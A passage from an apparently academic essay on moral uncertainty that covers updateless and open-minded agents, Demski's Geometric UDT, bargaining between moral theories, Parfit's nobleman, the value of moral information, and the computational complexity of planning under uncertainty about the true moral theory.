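Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and responds to it. She gets 0 if she dares and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other driver dares, and −10 if they crash. Being updateless, she adopts a policy of always daring, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve. Instead, she sees the predictor dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that she might be facing a "crazy" type who dares whatever she does.

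If Alice is closed-minded, she ignores the new thought and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy drivers at the start and picks the policy that would have been best then. Always daring is worth −10 times that probability. Swerving when the other driver dares is worth −1, because a normal predictor would take advantage of it. So she swerves if the revised prior is above 10%. An agent who updated in the ordinary way would swerve at any probability, since the other driver has already dared.

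Open-minded agents are easier to exploit. A normal predictor who foresees this can dare on purpose to make Alice think of the crazy type and swerve. Macé and colleagues prove that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy it now judges to have been best at the outset. They consider following that policy more important. They leave open whether an agent should also be open-minded about its values.

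This kind of open-mindedness is more limited than Lloyd's repair. Lloyd has the person imagine that she always had her present evidence, whereas an open-minded updateless person corrects only the prior. Suppose Nadia overlooked some reasons to doubt that the universe was large when she made her bargain, and now thinks she should have given a large universe a prior probability of 10% instead of 50%. If her theories bargained again with that prior, she would still spend nothing on the future in the small universe. She would spend something on it only if the revised prior were below about 0.2%, because the stakes in a large universe are so high that the utilitarian delegates would accept the bargain for even a small prior chance of one.

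### Geometric UDT

*Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) turns the idea of bargaining between hypotheses into a definite rule. Demski starts with the problem of an AI system that must learn what humans value. Its designers have narrowed human values to two possibilities, puppies or rainbows, and think them equally likely. The system will find out which is right seconds after they switch it on. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

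If each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens when it is true, the best policy is to find out which hypothesis is true and act on it. But a hypothesis might also assign value to what the system would have done if that hypothesis were false. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". The table gives the average value of each policy before the system has learned anything.

| Policy | Hypotheses count only their own world | Hypotheses count both worlds |
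|---|---|---|
| Always puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Whichever humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Whichever humans don't value | 0 | 95 |

An updateless system with nosy hypotheses always makes rainbows, even after it learns that humans value puppies. Jenny's policy ignored the evidence in the same way when she scored her theories with her overall probability of being persuaded.

Demski's solution is to use ordinary updating as the disagreement point. The system then chooses the policy with the highest product of gains over that point across all the hypotheses. No hypothesis may do worse in expectation than it would under ordinary updating, so the system can't choose to always make rainbows, which would leave the puppy hypothesis with 0 instead of 90. In this example, however, the rule doesn't favour making what humans value over doing the reverse, which also gives the nosy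 hypotheses 90 and 100. The two policies tie, so the system needs a further instruction to stay with ordinary updating when there is nothing to gain.

One commenter objected that if both hypotheses are nosy, the system should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski answered that this would be right if people cared about puppies and rainbows equally. But if people have one set of true values and don't know which, they would do better with a system that serves whichever set is true. This amounts to preferring a guarantee for each hypothesis to the highest average over all of them.

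For Nadia, ordinary updating means spending 50 units on the future in either universe. This was the disagreement point in her original bargain, so Geometric UDT gives the same result as that bargain, with about 75 units for the future in the large universe and none in the small one. The guarantee covers what each theory expects before she learns the size of the universe, so it doesn't protect the future once the universe turns out to be small. If she counts "egoism in a large universe" and "egoism in a small universe" as separate hypotheses, there is no longer a bargain, as happened when egoism had two delegates. Demski's rule therefore needs a way to decide which hypotheses to separate, much as My Favourite Theory needed a way to count theories.

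### Directly opposed hypotheses

Demski points out another problem with the rule. Suppose Nadia also has 1% credence in a theory on which she must fast on Fridays, and 1% in a second theory on which fasting is exactly as wrong as it is right on the first. Nothing else matters on either theory. Whatever is better on one is equally worse on the other, so both gains are zero under every eligible policy, and so is the whole product. The rule therefore ranks Nadia's trade between universes equal to no trade, although the trade is better on utilitarianism and egoism and makes no difference on the theories about fasting. Weighting the gains by credence doesn't help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

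A commenter asked whether one conflicting pair really makes the whole method fail, and Demski agreed that it does. In this version of the case, Nadia can fix the problem fairly simply by leaving out of the product any theory that couldn't gain under any eligible policy, while still refusing policies that make that theory worse off. The fasting theories then drop out, and she chooses the trade.

This doesn't work if the trade matters on the opposed theory. Suppose Nadia has 1% credence in a theory that reverses every total utilitarian judgement. On that theory, the trade is worse than ordinary updating by exactly as much as it is better on utilitarianism, so the theory can veto it. If the set of hypotheses is so broad that each has an exact opposite, no policy can be better than ordinary updating on one hypothesis without being worse on another. Demski expects this to happen often with machine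 learning.

He tentatively suggests bargaining only within a "winning coalition", a set of hypotheses that very probably includes the true one. Nadia could then leave out the reversed theory and make the trade. But every theory outside the coalition loses the guarantee that made the rule attractive, and a theory with a 1% probability may be true. She could instead measure each theory's gain from the worst it could get, so that two opposed theories can both have positive gains. Then no theory has a guarantee based on ordinary updating. With the two theories about fasting, she would toss a coin each Friday. She would spend all her money on the future if the universe were large and, as before, none of it if the universe were small.

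## Learning about ethics

A complete policy specifies what to do after each change a person foresees in their credences about moral theories, and each change is treated as evidence about which theory is true. But people come across moral theories they had never imagined, and their views sometimes change even though they have learned nothing. A policy also has to cover how much time and money they choose to spend on finding out what is right.

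### Theories nobody has thought of

Kira has 0.6 credence in Human Welfare and 0.4 in Animal Welfare. In April she hears of a third theory, Stewardship, on which people owe special care to the animals they raise but nothing to wild ones. In March she had no credence in Stewardship, not even a credence of zero, because she couldn't have said what it was.

In *Bayesian Variations*, Vallinder (2018) calls this kind of change awareness growth. One of his examples is Judith Jarvis Thomson's story in which you wake up connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Someone who has never heard the story has no attitude at all about whether you must stay connected, which is different from suspending judgement. Vallinder thinks awareness growth is common in ethics, because people reason back and forth between verdicts about cases and general principles,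 and either can be new to them.

Bayes's rule moves credence among possibilities a person already has in mind, so Kira can't use it to decide how much credence to give Stewardship. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which allows a person to shift credence from the old possibilities to a new one as long as the ratios between the old ones stay the same. Kira's ratio is 3 to 2, so the rule allows her to give Stewardship 0.1, leaving 0.54 and 0.36, or 0.5, leaving 0.3 and 0.2.

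Even this may be too strict. Vallinder reports a counterexample from Orri Stefánsson and Katie Steele. Your partner said she would be working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house that evening and conclude that they are having an affair. Then somebody points out that they might be planning a surprise party for you. Your credence in the affair should probably fall by a larger proportion than your credence that she is overworked. Kira could be in a similar position. If she believes Animal Welfare mainly because it explains why keeping pigs in crates is wrong, and Stewardship explains this just as well, Animal Welfare should lose a larger share of its credence than Human Welfare does.

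Vallinder thinks a rule from the philosopher Richard Bradley escapes this problem. The rule requires Kira to keep her old credences on the supposition that one of her old possibilities is true. But on that supposition, Human Welfare and Animal Welfare still have credences of 0.6 and 0.4, so their ratio is still 3 to 2. The rule therefore seems to fail in the same case.

Two people could therefore start with the same credences, hear of the same theory, and end up with very different credences without either of them breaking a rule. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) introduces *Extended Bayesianism*, which adds some constraints for a person who learns something and becomes aware of new possibilities at the same time, such as a patient whose doctor tells him that his suspected disease comes in two variants. It reduces to ordinary updating when the person becomes aware of no new possibilities. A rule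 like this might help Kira if she hears of Stewardship together with an argument for it, but it can't help her write a policy in March, before she can describe the theory.

### Reseating, reserving and reopening

Jenny has already let two people die instead of killing one. Next year she is due to fund work to prevent extinction, which is the other half of the bargain between her moral theories. Before she does, she thinks of a third theory and gives it 0.2 credence, leaving 0.4 each for utilitarianism and commonsense morality. On the new theory, letting the two die was 10 units better than killing one, and helping the homeless is 10 units better than working to prevent extinction.

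Jenny could hold a new parliament, with delegates for all three theories, to decide whatever remains undecided. The Nash rule, applied to the donation alone, gives the homeless a 60% chance of receiving it, since theories with 0.6 of the credence favour them. The utilitarian delegates would then probably lose the donation, as can happen whenever Jenny bargains again after the first choice is settled.

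Another possibility is to give some credence to "none of the above" from the beginning. Philosophers call this a catch-all, and Vallinder notes the objection that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a proposition they don't understand. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper about agents who revise their models of cause and effect, makes the related point that an agent who knows she is overlooking some models can shift a little probability onto them only if she knows which ones they are.

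In a parliament, the delegates in the reserved seats would have no scores to bargain with. If they count every policy as equally good, their factor in the Nash product is the same for every policy and doesn't affect the choice. They could instead vote to keep money and options available for any theory discovered later. That seems reasonable for Jenny's donation, which she could postpone, but it wouldn't have helped with the killing, where somebody dies either way. The reserve may also be the wrong size. If Jenny reserves 0.1 and then assigns 0.2 to the new theory, the other delegates lose seats anyway.

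Jenny could instead reopen the policy by asking what all three theories would have agreed to at the outset if she had thought of them then. Macé and colleagues' open-minded agents do this for facts they had overlooked. With credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, Jenny would still let the two die and fund extinction work under the Nash rule. She would give the homeless some chance of the money only if her credence in the new theory were above about 32%, with the rest split equally between the other two.

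For someone who bargains, reopening the bargain looks like the best of these responses, since it keeps the old trade unless the new theory is fairly probable. But it applies the new theory to a choice that has already been made. If killing one had been better by 10 on that theory, the reopened bargain would have included a 21% chance of killing and a 21% chance of funding the homeless. Only the donation is still undecided. Jenny could keep the 21% chance of funding the homeless, or she could treat the deaths as fixed and bargain over the donation alone. The Nash rule would then make up for the new theory's earlier loss by raising the chance to 34%.

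Under MEC with fixed exchange rates, Jenny adds a term for the new theory and leaves the other rates alone. She still has to find a rate for that theory, and she can't work it out from her earlier decisions.

### The nobleman's promise

Hedden adapts his story about the Russian nobleman from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Parfit's version, a young socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

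In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Ordinarily, a person who has received a promise can release the other person from it, whatever the promise said. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. There are exceptions when something clouds a person's judgement, as with a smoker who has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes. But Parfit supposes nothing has clouded the nobleman's judgement. So his wife can think she is still bound only if she thinks she made her promise to someone else, the young man she married, and that her husband is a later self who can't release her from it. Parfit finds this way of thinking natural and defends it.

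Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the argument proves too much. If a promise binds only the self who makes it, the young man had no right to give away land that a later self would inherit. The wife has presumably also changed over twenty years, so she may be a later self who never promised anything. Beck adds that if her husband's change is like a death, she is his widow and no longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

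Beck's objection creates a dilemma for anyone who wants a complete policy to protect a person from her later self. If Kira's views drift so far that she becomes a different self, her March self had no authority over the later self's birthday dinner. If they don't, she is still the person who made the policy, and it is unclear why she can't drop it, as the general can drop his order. Appealing to successive selves therefore gives the policy little support, and defending it requires a reason to distrust the change of mind itself.

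### Telling evidence from drift

Bayes's rule gives such a reason. A change of mind is evidence against a theory only if it was more likely if the theory is false than if it is true. For example, the young nobleman might have 0.9 credence in socialism and 0.1 in a theory on which he may keep his land. He thinks there is a 50% chance that comfort alone will make him give up his ideals, whichever theory is true. Otherwise he will study the question honestly and then reject socialism with probability 0.2 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false.

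| What he can establish in middle age | Credence in socialism that his policy should use |
|---|---|
| Comfort wore away his ideals | 0.9 |
| He rejected socialism after honest study | 0.69 |
| He rejected socialism, but he can't tell why | 0.86 |

In all three cases, the middle-aged man himself might have a credence of 0.1. So the policy should depend on both what he ends up believing and why he changed his mind.

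In Vallinder's discussion of moral evidence, another person's moral opinion is evidence if hearing it should make you more confident that the opinion is right. Guilt is evidence for someone who believes it is a sign of wrongdoing, but not for someone who thinks it merely keeps people obedient. A person who already knew that she would feel guilty learns nothing when she does. By the same reasoning, if the nobleman knew that owning an estate would make property rights seem natural to him, he learns nothing when they begin to.

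However, he will probably put himself in the second row of the table. He could check what he read and when, and whether the same arguments have persuaded people who own no land. But the probabilities in the policy come from the young man, who can't be trusted completely either. If the young man believes that every defence of property is just a symptom of wealth, his policy will treat every argument against socialism as drift, and he will never learn from any of them. He may also have picked up his socialism from his friends without much thought.

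MacAskill and colleagues credit Christian Tarsney with a similar worry, that people who change their moral views after studying ethics may be showing overconfidence instead of learning. They agree that people often react too strongly to new moral arguments. But self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo also stop people from changing their minds when they should. So we can't assume that the later view is the corrupted one.

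A middle-aged nobleman who chooses one action at a time acts on his current credences, wherever they came from, so he revokes the gift. He could do better by using the credences his evidence supports instead of the ones he happens to have. MacAskill and colleagues leave open which of these a theory of moral uncertainty should use. If Hedden is right that a body of evidence supports a single set of beliefs, a man whose evidence hasn't changed should have the same credences as before, and we can criticise his new ones without mentioning his youth. He also knows now that wealth tends to change people's politics, so he can discount his own opinion and arrive at 0.86 without deferring to his younger self.

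In principle, then, both ways of deciding can handle drift. In practice, separate choice depends on the older man's honesty about himself, and it doesn't protect him if he can't see that he has drifted. A binding policy depends on the younger man's forecast. If the older man has in fact learned something that his younger self refused to count as evidence, he can't use it under the policy.

### What moral information is worth

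People can also set out to learn about ethics. MacAskill and colleagues use "moral information" for anything that should change a person's credence in a basic moral claim, including arguments, experiences and intuitions. They value it the way economists value a weather forecast. Its value is the expected choiceworthiness of deciding with the information minus that of deciding without it, so information that couldn't change the decision has no value.

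The main example is the head of a foundation with $10 million to give away. She can fund malaria nets, which provide one extra year of healthy human life per $100, or 100,000 years in total. Or she can fund campaigns against battery cages, which give 3,800 hens a year outside a cage per $100. She is 99% sure that this has no value, but has 1% credence that a cage-free year for a hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If it is, the campaigns are worth 3.8 million healthy human years. Their expected value is therefore 38,000 years, so she should fund the nets.

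If she could find out for certain whether the hens matter, she would have a 1% chance of learning that they do, in which case she would switch and gain 3.7 million human years. The expected gain from the information is 1% of that, or 37,000 years. Since she can buy a year for $100, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for the information on top of the $10 million. If the money had to come out of the $10 million, she could spend up to about 27% of it on the information.

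Philosophy doesn't offer certainty, so MacAskill and colleagues also consider how much she should pay to find out which side the philosophical literature supports when that literature is right only some of the time.

| How often the literature is right | Her credence that hens matter if it says they do | The most she should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 8.3% | $2.3 million |
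| 75% | 2.9% | about $300,000 |
| 70% | 2.3% | nothing |

If the literature is right 70% of the time, even a favourable finding would leave the campaigns worth only 87,400 human years, so she would fund the nets anyway. On these figures, the literature is worth consulting only if it is right at least about 73% of the time.

They also describe Sophie, who could save a hundred lives abroad by working for a charity, or become a lawyer and make the lives of 22 relatives 30% better. She is 95% confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5% confident that they matter equally. If saving a stranger is worth 1 unit on the first view, and a benefit to her family counts for the same on both views, becoming a lawyer is worth 660 units and working for the charity 595. Learning the truth would have a 5% chance of gaining 9,340 units, so it is worth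 467 units, or about 28 years of work as a lawyer. If studying ethics would settle the question, she should be willing to spend a little over sixteen years of a forty-year career on it.

MacAskill and colleagues don't recommend sixteen years of study, since a few years might teach Sophie most of what she needs. They also note that people usually achieve more late in their careers, so a delay would lose more value. But the figure depends even more on the exchange rate. Suppose we hold the value of saving a stranger constant across the two views instead of the value of helping her family. If the impartial view is true, the law is then worth only 6.6 units and the charity 100, so the information is worth 5% of 93.4, or 4.67 units. Sophie should then give up less than four months to study. Choosing one exchange rate over the other can therefore change the time a person should spend studying ethics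 by a factor of more than fifty, and she has to choose before she starts.

### Whether delegates would vote for inquiry

These calculations use MEC. Plant doubts that someone who handles moral uncertainty by bargaining between theories can value moral information in the same way, because each theory's delegate is already certain of that theory and wants resources for it. In his example, a philanthropist has 40% credence in theory A and 60% in theory B, and suspects that studying more moral philosophy would leave her with 50% in each. Plant concludes that A's delegate would oppose studying and B's would support it. But A's share would rise, so A's delegate should support studying and B's should oppose it. The example also conflicts with Bayes's rule, because if she expects to end up at 50%, her credence should already be 50%.

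Even without these slips, it seems that a theory likely to lose credence should resist inquiry. The reply is that each delegate should forecast the results on the supposition that its own theory is true, as theories do when they evaluate a complete policy. True theories tend to do well out of inquiry. Let cᵢ be the person's credence in theory i now and cᵢ(e) her credence after evidence e. If theory i is true, her average later credence in it is

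Σ P(e | i) × cᵢ(e) = Σ P(e) × cᵢ(e)² / cᵢ ≥ cᵢ

where Σ means adding up over all the possible evidence. The equals sign is Bayes's rule. The inequality holds because the average of the squares of some numbers is never less than the square of their average, and the average of cᵢ(e) is cᵢ.

For example, suppose a person has 0.5 credence in a theory and will hear news that favours the true theory 60% of the time. Her credence will move to 0.6 or 0.4. If the theory is true, her new credence will average 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

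The delegates make their forecasts before the evidence arrives, and the person then updates on the actual evidence, so the delegates can't rig the result.

*Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) proves the same inequality and gives an example that fits Plant's worry well. Alice has 0.1 credence that a die is loaded so that it has a 20% chance of landing on five, and otherwise thinks it is fair. She throws it once. Her credence that it is loaded rises to about 0.118 if it lands on five and falls to about 0.096 if it doesn't. If the die is in fact loaded, the second result has an 80% chance, but her credence after the throw still averages about 0.1006. A delegate for the loaded die would therefore expect to lose votes on most throws but gain slightly on average.

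The average logarithm of the credence also rises, a stronger result that I. J. Good credited to Alan Turing. So even a delegate who minds a halving of its votes as much as it welcomes a doubling should vote for free inquiry. *Posterior Probabilities* (2020) compares the whole range of possible results and shows that someone who knows a claim is true always gives more probability to high later credences in it than the person who is still unsure does.

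### More votes and worse outcomes

A delegate wants votes only as a means to its theory's preferred outcomes, and more votes don't always bring those outcomes. Suppose that, in the earlier example of Kira's birthday dinner, her credence in Human Welfare is 0.6 and getting the right dish is worth 1 unit on each theory. She can either hear her friend's argument, which will move that credence to 0.4 or 0.8, or stay at home.

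| | Human Welfare's average votes, if it is true | Its chance of getting the pie | Animal Welfare's average votes, if it is true | Its chance of getting the curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home, larger bloc decides | 60% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Hear the argument, larger bloc decides | 67% | 67% | 50% | 75% |
| Stay at home, lottery by credence | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Hear the argument, lottery by credence | 67% | 67% | 50% | 50% |

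Under a lottery, both blocs want Kira to hear her friend out. Under majority rule, Human Welfare already controls the dinner, so extra votes are useless to it. If Kira hears her friend out, Human Welfare expects more votes but a smaller chance of the pie, so it uses its majority to keep her at home. My Favourite Theory gives the same result, and Kira should even give up as much as a third of a unit to avoid an argument she could hear without giving up anything.

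This would be very odd advice for someone deciding under ordinary uncertainty. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who updates by Bayes's rule and maximises expected value, since she can always ignore it. The theorem applies to Kira if she uses MEC with a fixed exchange rate. At a rate of one to one, staying at home is worth 0.6, and hearing the argument is worth 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.7.

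The theorem doesn't cover Human Welfare's delegate, because that delegate may not be the one who decides after the argument. If Kira bargains over complete policies, one of her options is "hear the argument and order the pie anyway". A free argument can then only add to the available policies, so it can't lower the highest Nash product if the disagreement point stays the same.

Bargaining in advance also matters when inquiry costs money. Suppose a donor has 100 units of money and 0.5 credence in each of two theories, and can buy a study that will favour the true theory 60% of the time. Under each theory, only money that goes to its own cause has value, so without the study the donor's money has an expected value of 50 under each.

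| How the donor divides the money after the study | Each theory expects | The most they would pay for the study |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to her updated credences | 52% of what is left | 3.8 units |
| Everything to the cause the study favours, as agreed in advance | 60% of what is left | 16.7 units |

MEC with equal units also gives 16.7, so a donor who always divides her money by her current credences undervalues the study by more than three quarters, because she makes little use of its results. Plant suggests seating some undecided delegates to represent the value of learning. But an undecided delegate would face the same moral uncertainty as the donor and would need a rule for dealing with it. Under the agreement in the second row, the donor gets the full value from the study with only her existing two delegates.

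Delegates may also favour the wrong kind of inquiry. If the donor weights their votes by whatever credences she ends up with, each delegate has a reason to send her to a charismatic lecturer, like the one in Jenny's case, who would convince her of its theory whether or not it is true. If she updated by Bayes's rule, the lecture wouldn't change her mind, and no delegate would have that reason. So before she lets the delegates vote on what to study, she has to count only the changes of mind that her evidence supports, which the nobleman found hard to do.

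## The cost of computing a complete policy

Suppose Kira will face ten choices, each between two options. Between each choice and the next, she hears a moral argument that either persuades her or doesn't. A complete policy needs an instruction at each choice for every series of reactions she could have had by then. That means one instruction for the first choice, two for the second, four for the third, and so on up to 512 for the tenth, or 1,023 in all. Since each instruction can be either of two options, there are 2^1023 complete policies, or about 9 × 10^307, far too many to compare one by one.

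That sounds hopeless, but Kira doesn't have to compare the policies one by one.

### Fewer comparisons than policies

If her exchange rates are fixed and no choice affects later options, she can settle each situation separately, which takes 1,023 comparisons. Only ten of those situations will arise, so if she waits to decide until each one does, she needs only ten comparisons.

If a choice does affect later ones, she can use backward induction, starting with the last choice. At each earlier choice, an option is worth its own score plus the probability-weighted average value of the situations it could lead to, assuming she takes the best option in each.

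For example, a donor has equal credence in two theories, treats a unit of value as equal under both, and can make her only grant now or next year. Under each theory, a grant to its own cause is worth 10 now and 9 next year, and a grant to the other cause is worth 0. If she waits, she will read a study that favours the true theory 60% of the time. Whatever the study finds, she will then have 0.6 credence in the theory it favours, so next year's best grant is worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. A grant now is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she waits.

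The work of computing a complete policy depends on how much of the past Kira has to keep track of. If each argument favours one of two theories and all the arguments are equally reliable, her credences depend only on how many arguments favoured each theory, not on their order. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) uses a similar shortcut for an agent that is unsure which of a few models is correct. The agent plans from its current credences in the models rather than from everything it has seen.

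| What Kira has to keep track of | Situations, ten choices | Situations, twenty choices |
|---|---|---|
| How many arguments favoured each theory | 55 | 210 |
| That, and how often she chose each kind of option | 385 | 2,870 |
| Every argument, in order | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| Every argument and every choice, in order | 349,525 | about 367 billion |

Doubling the number of choices multiplies the work by less than eight in the first two rows and by about a million in the last row.

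### Searching for exchange rates

Under the Nash rule, Kira can't start from fixed rates, because the rates depend on how much each theory gains from the whole policy, but she can guess them. With two theories, she picks a value for one unit of the second theory in units of the first, uses backward induction to find the best policy at that rate, and works out each theory's gain from it. The first theory's gain divided by the second's is the rate this policy implies. If her guess was too high, the policy favours the second theory too much and the implied rate is lower than the guess; if it was too low, the implied rate is higher. She can therefore halve the remaining range with each guess, and twenty guesses narrow it to about a millionth of its original width. With 1,023 situations, that takes about 20,000 comparisons.

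Jenny would finish almost at once. If she guesses that a commonsense unit is worth ten utilitarian units, the best policy is to let the two die and fund extinction work. Each theory gains 19 from this policy, which implies a rate of one to one. The policy is also best at that rate, so she can stop.

Sometimes two policies tie at the final rate, and the bargain is a lottery between them. With more theories, Kira has to search over several rates at once, but the lotteries stay small. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that a planner who could be in any of n environments never needs a lottery over more than n policies. The proof is geometric and applies equally to n moral theories.

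Bargaining is still more work than MEC. Before her first choice, Kira needs to know each theory's gain, which is an average over every situation that could arise. She also needs a disagreement point. If she uses the random dictator point, she first has to find the best policy according to each theory. She could save effort by averaging over a few thousand simulated futures, but only if she can describe the possible futures.

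### Supplying the numbers

A computer could do this arithmetic in a fraction of a second, but knowing what to enter is much harder. With four theories, as at Kira's first dinner, ten choices require at least 80 scores, one for each option on each theory. If the scores depend on which arguments she has heard, she needs 8,184. She also needs the probability that each argument will persuade her if a given theory is true. She needs 36 of these probabilities if her reactions to different arguments are independent, and 2,044 if each reaction depends on the earlier ones. If an argument could also leave her undecided, the number of situations rises from 1,023 to 29,524.

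In any case, nobody gives her a list of ten choices. Newberry and Ord point out that real life isn't divided into neat decisions, and that anyone using a theory of moral uncertainty has to decide how to define the options.

The probabilities don't always have to be accurate. Jenny's policy depended only on whether her credence in utilitarianism would fall below 5%, so a rough forecast was enough. But she was forecasting her reaction to only one book. With a series of arguments, she might have to suppose that a particular moral theory is true and estimate the effect of the ninth argument given her reactions to the first eight, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that.

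The scores can be hard to compute even for someone who is certain of her theory. Szabo and Modgil, drawing on a 2024 paper by Stenseke, give three reasons why consequentialist theories are computationally demanding to apply: the number of possible actions grows very rapidly, predicting effects under uncertainty takes a lot of computation, and so does predicting what other agents will do. They assume that rule-based theories take little computation by comparison, though they acknowledge that this is disputed. If they are right, a planner who runs out of time will have more accurate scores for rule-based theories than for consequentialist ones.

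### The true theory as a hidden state

Computer scientists have studied a problem with much the same structure, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent acts in a world whose state it can't fully see. Each action may change the state and earns a reward that depends on the state. The agent then makes an observation, from which it learns something about the state. To model moral uncertainty, we can make the true moral theory part of the state. The true theory never changes and the agent never sees it directly, but the rewards depend on it. Arguments are observations that are more likely if some theories are true than if others are.

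David Abel and two colleagues built a small model of this kind in 2016. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe one of its examples, "Cake or Death". An agent doesn't know whether the right act is to bake three people a cake or to kill them. Baking scores 1 if baking is right, and killing scores 3 if killing is right. The agent can also ask a companion, who reveals the answer. If a wrong act scores 0 and the two possibilities are equally likely, baking immediately is worth 0.5, killing immediately 1.5, and asking first 2, so the agent asks. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that, in this model, killing the three people is the best act in one of the two states. The model also assumes an exchange rate, because it puts the 1 and the 3 on the same scale.

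Larger problems of this kind can be extremely hard to solve. A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is in NP if someone can check a proposed solution that quickly, and in PSPACE if some method solves it using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, however long that takes. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem.

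In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning a fixed number of steps ahead in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. According to *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022), even getting within a fixed distance of the best possible score is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

The moral version is in general no easier, even though the hidden theory never changes. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, considers an assistant that has to infer a person's goal from her actions. The goal stays the same throughout, as a true moral theory would, but choosing the assistant's best action is still PSPACE-complete. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) reports that planning is also PSPACE-hard when chance picks one of several known environments at the start and the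 agent isn't told which. Even finding the best policy that ignores the past is NP-hard in this setting, as *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) notes.

Brice and colleagues do not assume that the planner has a probability for each environment, and look for the policy with the best worst-case result across environments. They note that having several possible environments is equivalent to having several reward functions, which is closer to having several moral theories. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows which special cases are easier.

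| What the planner doesn't know | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the present state or the environment | P | Bovy and colleagues |
| Which of several environments she is in | PSPACE-complete | Bovy and colleagues |
| The unchanging goal of the person she is helping | PSPACE-complete | Fern and colleagues |
| Which environment she is in, and parts of its state | PSPACE-complete | Brice and colleagues |
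| The same, but actions and observations involve no chance | NP-complete | Bovy and colleagues |

The last row doesn't help someone learning about ethics. If chance played no part in how she reacted to arguments, each argument would either settle the question between two theories, as Lloyd's oracle does, or give her no evidence about it.

Having only a few theories might help more. In *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent can come as close as it likes to certain success, whichever environment it is in. This problem is PSPACE-complete in general but in P if the number of environments is fixed. However, it involves achieving one goal with near certainty, whereas a morally uncertain person usually has to accept losses on some theories in exchange for gains on others.

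These results describe how the amount of computation grows in the hardest cases, and Kira's may not be one of them. If she uses fixed exchange rates and never expects to learn anything about ethics, she can combine her theories into a single credence-weighted score and plan as though she were certain of it. If she will learn, but her choices don't affect what she can do or find out later, she can decide as she goes. In the hard cases, she will learn and her choices do affect what she can do or find out later, as when she has to decide which arguments to look into while some of her options are expiring.

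Even if somebody computed the best policy, it might be too long to write down. With fifty choices and one argument between each choice and the next, a policy with one bit per situation would fill about 140 terabytes. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) calls policies that depend on the whole history generally impractical for this reason. Someone with fixed exchange rates and separable choices avoids the problem because she only has to remember the rates.

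### Trolleys and stolen insulin

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) is an early attempt to build such an agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error, guided by rewards. Ecoffet and Lehman give each moral theory its own reward function and a fixed credence, which the designer could choose or take from a survey. If the theories share a scale, ordinary training on the credence-weighted sum of the rewards is enough. Otherwise, the agent chooses every action by a vote among the theories. Each theory's vote is based on the action's expected total reward under that theory, given what the agent will actually do afterwards. This estimate would be too high if it assumed that the theory would control all the later actions.

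"Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty" tests two voting systems. In Nash voting, named after the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash bargaining solution, every theory gets the same budget of votes for a whole episode and can cast them for or against any action at any step. The system multiplies each theory's votes by the credence in that theory. In variance voting, the theories can't vote strategically, and the system maximises expected choiceworthiness (MEC) using scores normalised by variance.

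The tests use simple grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A trolley is heading towards X people, and the agent can divert it towards one bystander. Under utilitarianism, everyone harmed counts, while under the deontological theory, only the people the agent harms by intervening count. Other versions add a second trolley, a large man whom the agent can push onto the track, or a "doomsday" option that is terrible under both theories.

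| Test | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| One trolley | The theory with more credence wins, whatever X is | Diverts the trolley more often as X rises |
| Two trolleys, one budget of votes | Takes some account of X at the first trolley | Takes account of X |
| Push the man, divert towards two people, or do nothing | Almost never chooses the compromise of diverting | Diverts when the credences are close |
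| Doomsday option added | Same choices as before | Does nothing more often |

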